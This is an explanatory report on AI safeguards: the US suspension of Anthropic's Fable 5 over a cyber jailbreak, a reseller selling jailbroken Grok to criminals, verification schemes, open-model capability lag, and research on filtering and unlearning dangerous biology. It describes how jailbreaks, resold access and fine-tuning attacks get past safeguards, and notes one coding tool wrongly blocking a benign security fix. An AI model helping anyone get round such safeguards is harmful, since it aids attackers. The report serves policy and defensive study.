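At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

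According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it described as essentially asking for routine repair work on a particular piece of software. It is hard for a classifier to block such requests without also blocking useful work, because programmers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it.

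The government did not publish the legal basis for its order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the Commerce Department probably relied on export-control rules, which cover technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public consultation, as it did to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

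Under these rules, a model's weights are fairly clearly technology, but users of a closed model never receive them. Dangerous answers might count as controlled information. It is much less clear that using a model over the internet is an export. American export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use software on American servers, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

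### What the retrained classifier changed

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that, by its own measurements, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when the classifier fails to block the technique, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

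On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

The 99% figure measures how well the repair works against one technique, and is little evidence of how it would do against others. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

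### Biology, and the later Fable models

Anthropic later loosened its safeguards for biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help a malicious researcher. The company judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of how hard it is to separate good and bad uses. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom.

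By 7 August, Anthropic staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, Fable then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. If Anthropic is right that the requests Fable now answers itself are safe, most of the earlier biology reroutings were false alarms.

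Unlike moving the cut-off alone, retraining can achieve this without reducing protection. In the earlier example, suppose a better classifier gives harmful requests an average score of 4 instead of 3. The provider can then raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5 and still miss only 0.6% of harmful requests, while the share of harmless requests it blocks falls from 31% to 6.7%. Anthropic reports that its retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it has not published a miss rate alongside the 85%.

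Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork benefited most. Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable for much of their work.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic adjusted the safeguards again and added privacy protections for business users when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable still had strong cyber and biology safeguards. The clearest difference from June is wider access to Mythos, which lets users avoid those safeguards. When Fable 5 launched, only Glasswing partners had access to Mythos, with a few biologists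 to follow. By the time of Fable 5.2, organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through two expanded verification programmes.

### Was the jailbreak serious enough for a recall?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as making a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort when it refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

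Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if governments recalled models over jailbreaks like this, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak.

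This is strong evidence that the particular answers in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. If the researchers tried it on software with easy flaws, weaker models would find those flaws too, even if Fable could find flaws in harder software that they would miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report. Its first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws. Its 30 June account also mentioned the exploit code, and Fable's classifiers are supposed to block exploit writing.

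The government published even less. It released no technical evidence for the claim about a cyber weapon, so outsiders could not check it. EFF, a digital-rights group, called the controls haphazard because other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary testing scheme. It also cited an open letter in which security experts objected that the order kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports the suspicion that officials used the jailbreak to punish a company they were already fighting over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which weakened the government's case.

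Anthropic had also weakened its own position. It was asking the public to trust its private judgment of a jailbreak just after having to apologise for a concealed safeguard. The government says the company also declined to act until it received an order, and CNAS likewise reports that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true if officials expected the company to act before they showed it a written report.

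### A scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four measures, and the sum of those scores determines its level.

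| Measure | What it assesses | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Little or none, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | More than one flaw, but apparently a narrow kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to use it | Probably a high score, since the request was simple |
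| Discoverability | How easily attackers could learn the technique | Uncertain: Amazon reported it to the authorities, but others might think of it |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. The Amazon finding would probably get that rating on Anthropic's evidence, but a high one on Sacks's account, which implies a large capability gain. The scale therefore can't settle the dispute until the two sides establish how much capability the jailbreak adds.

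Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how capability gain changes with time. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given an attacker something very valuable. Today the same answer would score zero for capability gain, because any scanner can find the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example for each end of the severity scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

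The developer can raise a rating above the calculated score but can't lower it. It might raise the rating if a jailbreak would take a long time to repair or becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This is a useful precaution, but the developer still controls the most important measure. It chooses which outputs to compare, and with which other models, and has an interest in a low score.

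CNAS would give that job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations on it and test it against other companies' models before recommending a response. Trying variations would help with the doubt about easy flaws. CNAS also suggests four measures. Three overlap with Anthropic's and cover how broadly a jailbreak works, how dangerous the answers are and how far the method could spread. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, although a technique that fails after one answer is much less useful for a cyberattack.

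Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It has also set up a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and is assembling a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### From voluntary tests to licensing

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models. It let companies volunteer to give the government early access, and it explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare attributes that statement to a fear that voluntary review would become licensing. The final version also cut the early-access period from the draft's 90 days to 30.

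The Fable case made it harder to regard the scheme as voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. It released the model broadly in July, after the administration reportedly approved. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as proof that the executive order had in effect created involuntary preapproval.

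The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues this at greater length. No single step amounts to licensing, but the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight may not feel free to decline a government request. OpenAI's customers had to wait, but the company's motives remain uncertain. It never said it had acted out of fear, and it had welcomed the executive order before any of this happened.

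The article accepts that the controls on Anthropic might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them too. It objects that officials can use such power in secret and without clear limits. It calls for Congress to pass a law letting the government restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic takes a similar position. Even in its 12 June protest, it supported letting the government block unsafe models, as long as a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

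The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found it still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may share their models with other governments. A developer therefore can't know in advance what kind of jailbreak would get its model withdrawn. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American companies can lose their flagship products with little warning.

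### Duties under European law

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties.

The Code calls for signatories to have safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. How robust they need to be depends partly on how the company releases the model. The Code's suggested safeguards include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse, screening requests and answers, and giving access only to vetted users.

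Signatories must also write a framework explaining how they will judge and reduce risks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, shows what such a framework might look like for an imaginary developer.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

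The Commission can therefore take a model off the European market, as the US government in effect did with Fable worldwide. The main difference is the procedure. The Act lists the Commission's powers publicly, allows talks with the provider before the Commission demands changes, and gives the provider a hearing before any fine. This process could be too slow if a jailbreak were already helping attackers. The Code also sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of hours that a safeguard must survive, so a provider and the Commission could still disagree about whether a jailbreak like Amazon's shows that a model's safeguards are inadequate.

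## Resold access to Grok, and checks on who the customer is

Withdrawing a model cuts off every customer at once. A provider can also act against a single customer, by closing an account or by asking for proof of identity before opening one. Both of these checks work less well when a customer secretly resells its access to people the provider has never dealt with.

### What ThreatDown found

Kriminal is a chatbot sold to criminals on the open web, with plans from free to $99 a month. Its sellers advertise it as an AI without guardrails and deny that it is a jailbreak of another company's model. But in August 2026, ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, reported in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* that Kriminal consists of a website, a cryptocurrency checkout and a jailbreak, and that it buys its answers from xAI and other AI companies.

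The main evidence that Kriminal runs on xAI's Grok is code that its website sends to visitors' browsers. The code names Grok as the primary engine for all chats and agent tasks, next to a link to the page where the operators top up their xAI credit. The chatbot also answered Grok when ThreatDown asked what it ran on. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats this as confirmation by a second method, but the answer adds little, because the operators could make the chatbot say anything they liked. The versions also differ, since the code lists Grok 3 models and the chatbot named Grok 4. The code is convincing on its own, because Kriminal had no obvious reason to invent a supplier that its advertising denied having.

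There is less evidence about Anthropic. The code lists Claude for long documents, at 15 cents a message, but doesn't show how Kriminal got access, and ThreatDown had no second source.

Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which is only about eight messages per user. ThreatDown did not measure how often the jailbreak works or connect the service to any attack, so its report provides good evidence of how criminals buy access but little evidence of how much that access helps them.

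xAI's terms of use, updated five days before the report came out, ban both jailbreaking and reselling Grok's answers. As of 19 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts.

At least one similar service came before Kriminal. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool built on Grok that someone offered on a criminal forum in February 2025. The problem also extends beyond xAI. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a commercial hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models.

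Resale also lets the cost of one jailbreak be spread across many customers. FAR.AI's researchers found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, which a reseller could recover from five customers on Kriminal's $12.99 monthly plan. They estimated that one for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 would cost $14,000 or more, which would take over a thousand monthly subscriptions to recover.

### Signals a provider could act on

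ThreatDown thinks services like Kriminal are hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. The company that carries the website's traffic doesn't know what the traffic is for, and the payment company doesn't know what the customer bought. That is less true of xAI, which receives the requests sent to Grok.

Kriminal adds the same block of text to every request, so once xAI has a copy of that text, it can search its logs for other requests containing it, including any from accounts the operators open later. To get a copy, xAI could buy a $12.99 Kriminal subscription, ask a distinctive question and look for that question in its logs. The operators could change the text, but xAI could then repeat the purchase.

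Without a tip from outside, resale is harder to recognize. An account that sends requests on behalf of hundreds of unrelated people looks much like one that runs a successful app. It becomes more suspicious if the account holder has no known product, attaches no identifiers for its users and triggers unusually many blocks. A provider can see that combination only in logs that cover many conversations.

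Suspending an account then costs the reseller whatever it takes to open another. If a new account costs *C* dollars and the provider takes *T* days to find and close each one, the monthly cost is roughly:

cost of suspensions = 30 × *C* / *T*

Fast detection and identity checks work much better together than separately. Suppose a reseller has 1,000 customers paying $12.99 a month, so it takes in about $13,000 a month before paying for the model. If the provider takes 30 days to find each account and a new one costs $50, suspensions cost the reseller $50 a month. Finding accounts within a day raises that to $1,500, which the reseller can still afford. If an identity check also raises the price of a new account to $500, suspensions cost $15,000 a month and the reseller loses money.

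An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed data that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data included dozens of valid API keys and thousands of working session tokens, which keep a person logged in to technology and AI services. Okta sells login security, so it has an interest in the problem, but Sophos' *AI in the underground* also found sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Someone who buys a stolen key inherits the owner's good record, so the provider has to notice a sudden change in how the account is used.

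Providers can also pay people to report jailbreaks, or at least make reporting easy. Anthropic runs its reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that passes outsiders' findings to companies. The programme aims to find and fix serious jailbreaks before criminals use them. But a reward is unlikely to persuade someone who already resells access to report a jailbreak instead. The most Anthropic offered for a jailbreak in its first classifier test was $15,000, and the hypothetical reseller above takes in nearly that much every month. Rewards mainly attract honest researchers, whose reports are still useful because criminals may find the same weakness.

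### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Identity checks can also benefit customers, because a provider that knows who someone is can allow requests that it blocks for everyone else. This helps with dual-use questions, where no classifier can tell legitimate requests from harmful ones by their wording.

Anthropic first gave access to its chosen partners in Project Glasswing, who got Mythos 5 without Fable's cyber safeguards. After the June suspension, organisations also needed approval from the US government, which cleared a set of American ones first while Anthropic negotiated over the rest, including partners abroad.

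Anthropic has since widened access by letting security professionals apply to its Cyber Verification Program and biomedical research organisations apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI launched a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers have also tried storing dual-use knowledge in parts of a model that a provider could include only for trusted users.

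Such a programme has to be strict, because it attracts the people it is meant to exclude. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100, or one in 10,000, are attackers. All 100 apply for looser safeguards, along with 10,000 honest security workers, and the vetting rejects 95% of the attackers. The five who get through make up about one in 2,000 of the verified users, five times the attackers' share of all customers. The provider is still much better off than if it had loosened the safeguards for everyone, because only five attackers benefit instead of 100, and it has an identity document for each of the five, although some may be false.

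Identity checks take up honest applicants' time and reduce their privacy. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an Estonian software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it partway through the repair. By his account, an exemption under the Cyber Verification Program would have required him to send Anthropic his ID or passport, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

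Instead, he used open models hosted in the European Union, including GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the repair. This is one angry blog post, and it doesn't show how often such blocks happen. But Anthropic's own categories treat debugging and secure coding as benign uses that Fable should allow, so the block looks like a false positive. Verification is a poor remedy for false positives like this, because a large security company can apply once for hundreds of staff, but a developer with a one-line fix will probably go elsewhere.

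Giving up exemptions from data retention may be a bigger obstacle for some firms than the wait. A company that has promised its clients not to leave code on other companies' servers may be unable to join at all. Anthropic has a reason for the condition, because with looser safeguards it has to rely more on reviewing use afterward.

### Criminals can use open models instead

The same engineer points out that criminals don't apply for approval, because they can use open models with the safeguards removed. If so, checks on customers mostly burden honest people. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes a similar view of the restrictions on Mythos. It describes a warning from the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

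Much of this is right. In July, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the website Hugging Face that their publishers labelled uncensored or something similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Many open models hardly need uncensoring. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its tests. Open models can also be much cheaper. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

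The Kriminal case supports the objection. xAI released Grok 3 in early 2025 and Grok 4 that summer, so by August 2026 Kriminal was selling access to a model at least a year old. Its operators could probably have downloaded a better model, and may have chosen Grok because renting a model requires no hardware. If xAI had closed their accounts, Kriminal's customers would have lost a cheap and easy service, but probably few capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

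The objection is weaker for the best closed models, because open models still trail them. Testers measure the lag by giving both kinds of model the same tasks, finding a closed model whose performance an open one matches, and counting the time between their releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The tests included 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert around 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure in October.

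| Tester and test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6–7 months |

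The US government's testers at CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI considers its simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them. Also, when a model stalls in one, the results don't show whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also warns against applying the result to other subjects, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

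An average lag can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The most serious outcome was the model running code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

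That advantage did not last long. Moonshot published the weights of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anyone could then download a model with roughly the ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners in June. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, but whatever it removed did not keep the model below that level.

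### What four to seven months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Its value depends on how quickly they find and repair flaws. If they fix a share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, the share left after *m* months is:

remaining flaws = (1 − *r*)^*m*

An organisation that fixes 20% of its remaining flaws each month still has 41% of them after four months and 21% after seven. One that fixes 5% a month still has 81% and 70%. A three-month delay therefore helps a software company with a large security team a lot, but does little for a hospital that rarely updates its machines.

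Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish the fix in their code before users receive the update, and anyone can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Finding flaws before attackers do therefore helps defenders less if users get the updates late.

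Some doubt that the delay prevents much harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the first Mythos model and that little had changed in the month after its release. He concluded that publishing Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may undersell the turbulence ahead. He also notes that an attacker needs more than a working exploit. In the Firefox case, the attacker still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

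Even if Lambert is right, a half-year delay in the acceleration gives defenders another half year to work. How many of them can use that time depends on verified access. In June, Glasswing's partners lost at least two weeks of their lead of about five months over open models because of the suspension. A developer blocked by the safeguards gets no lead, because he has to repair his product with the same open models that attackers use.

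## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Providers use classifiers and identity checks to try to keep a model's dangerous knowledge from the wrong people. They can also try to build a model that lacks the knowledge, so that even a perfect jailbreak would get nothing useful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit group that develops open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They focused mostly on open models but argue that closed models would benefit too.

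### Removing the text

The training data contained more than 400 million documents, and running a large model on all of them would have taken too much compute, so the researchers began with a list of keywords. They had a language model extract specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on subjects such as dual-use virology, then dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. They treated any document containing two or more of these terms as suspect.

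In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to read the flagged documents and return harmless ones to the training data. The classifier had to read only about one document in twelve, and the whole filtering process added 0.83% to the compute needed for training.

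The keyword list alone filtered one model's data, removing 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A second model's data was filtered with the same list for most of training, and the classifier was added for a final stage that contained more scientific papers. In that stage, the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filter still mistakenly removed a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid and a forum question about protecting a program's source code.

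Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers also trained a model with the same design and settings on unfiltered data, so they could attribute differences between the models to the filtering.

### A test that models can't guess their way through

Publishing a test of how to make a biological weapon would be dangerous, so O'Brien and colleagues used a proxy called WMDP-Bio. It is a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four answers, so random guessing scores 25%.

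But a model can do much better than that without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when the researchers gave them the possible answers without the questions. A filter could remove everything a model knew about the subject and appear to have failed, because the model would still guess well.

The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also made a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. It scores each one separately:

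score of an answer = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gives the answer's first token given the question, *p*₂ is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on for all *n* tokens. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

| Training data | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
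|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this rough correction, the unfiltered model could answer about 24% of the multiple-choice questions without guessing, and the model in the last row could answer 12%. When the models scored each answer option separately, the figures were 15% and 2%. Filtering removed at least half of the measured knowledge, and possibly nearly all of it, with no clear loss of general ability.

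The filter also removed some exam questions, so the filtered models might have scored lower because they had less practice with them. To test this, the researchers gave the filtered and unfiltered models extra training on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Each gained about two percentage points, so the gap remained.

The general tests provide little evidence of how much filtering would hurt legitimate biology work. Deep Ignorance excludes questions on virology and medical genomics from its main comparison because they overlap with what the filter was meant to remove. Someone developing a vaccine might find the filtered model much less useful.

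### Circuit breaking, and why unlearning is fragile

Filtering is expensive to apply to an existing model because the developer has to retrain it from scratch. Unlearning is much cheaper, so Deep Ignorance compares filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best unlearning methods.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed it to interrupt a model whenever it begins to produce something harmful. The developer collects examples of harmful and harmless text and records the model's activations as it reads them. The developer then trains the model to reduce this quantity:

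loss = *c*₁ × max(0, cos(*a*, *a*′)) + *c*₂ × |*b* − *b*′|

For harmful text, *a* is the original list of activations and *a*′ is the new one. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term pushes the new activations away from the original direction. For harmless text, *b* and *b*′ are the original and new activations, and the second term keeps them close together. The weights *c*₁ and *c*₂ change during training so that it focuses on the harmful text at first and treats both goals equally by the end.

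The resulting model tends to break down into nonsense partway through a harmful answer. In Zou and colleagues' tests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across direct requests and nine kinds of attack. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer, which works well against ordinary refusal training, succeeded 84.9% of the time before and 3.3% after. The model's general ability hardly changed.

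But the knowledge was still in the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used circuit breaking and seven other methods to make a similar Llama model unlearn the biology in WMDP-Bio. Circuit breaking did best overall, cutting the model's score from 70% to 26%. The best prompting attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best attack that changed the model itself raised it to 66%. Further training could undo the leading methods within 16 steps, each an update to the weights based on a small batch of text. One method held the score to 36%, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

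*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns with further training. A model's activations can vary in many directions, but a few account for most of the variation. Existing unlearning methods mainly change those few, and later training quickly changes them back. The paper's method targets the minor directions instead, and models recovered less of the knowledge when trained further. This explanation fits with the easily removed wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in 2023.

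### Filtering and circuit breaking under attack

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model, then attacked it alongside the filtered models. The table compares how the two defences performed on biology questions.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple-choice questions | Much lower score than the unfiltered model | Slightly lower still |
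| Ordinary questions, answers scored separately | Close to chance | Slightly higher |
| Prompt that includes 16 solved examples | Some protection | Better protection |
| Prompt with computer-optimised text | Better protection on average | Weaker protection |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | No effect on the score | Protection quickly lost |
| Fine-tuning on papers about the removed subjects | Score rises slowly | Protection lost after a little training |
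| Dangerous text supplied in the prompt | Little protection | Good protection |
| Fine-tuning and supplied text together | Fails | Fails |

Filtering and circuit breaking work about equally well against prompts alone, but they differ much more when an attacker can retrain the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contained none of the missing biology, was enough to disable circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

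In the hostile version, the researchers trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, making two passes through more than 24,000 papers on the filtered subjects. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, reports that the filtered models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

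In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, one of the researchers says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This is an overstatement, because the model's scores did rise with that training. EleutherAI claims only that filtering resists tampering, and hopes this resistance will be enough against attackers who have little data.

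*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) interprets the attack's result as showing that 10,000 steps could restore the lost knowledge, and estimates that someone with suitable data could do this for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they think the data would be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous information may be harder to collect than a harmless proxy. But the attack used published papers, so an attacker who knew which ones to choose would not have to pay for that work again.

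Data and cost are bigger obstacles with a closed model, because the attacker has to use the provider's fine-tuning service. At OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on 305 million tokens would have cost about $2,400, compared with less than 20 cents for the ten examples that removed most of that model's refusals. The attacker would also have to upload thousands of papers about dangerous biology, which a provider that checks training data at all should notice far more easily than ten conversations with an odd persona.

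### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model that wasn't trained on a paper can still read it if a user pastes it into the prompt or the model finds it through a web search. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking protected much better here because it interferes with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from.

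The researchers then combined filtering with circuit breaking. The resulting model resisted prompts containing solved examples better than a model with filtering alone, and it also answered questions poorly when given the abstracts. But no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstracts supplied. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the abstracts supply the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

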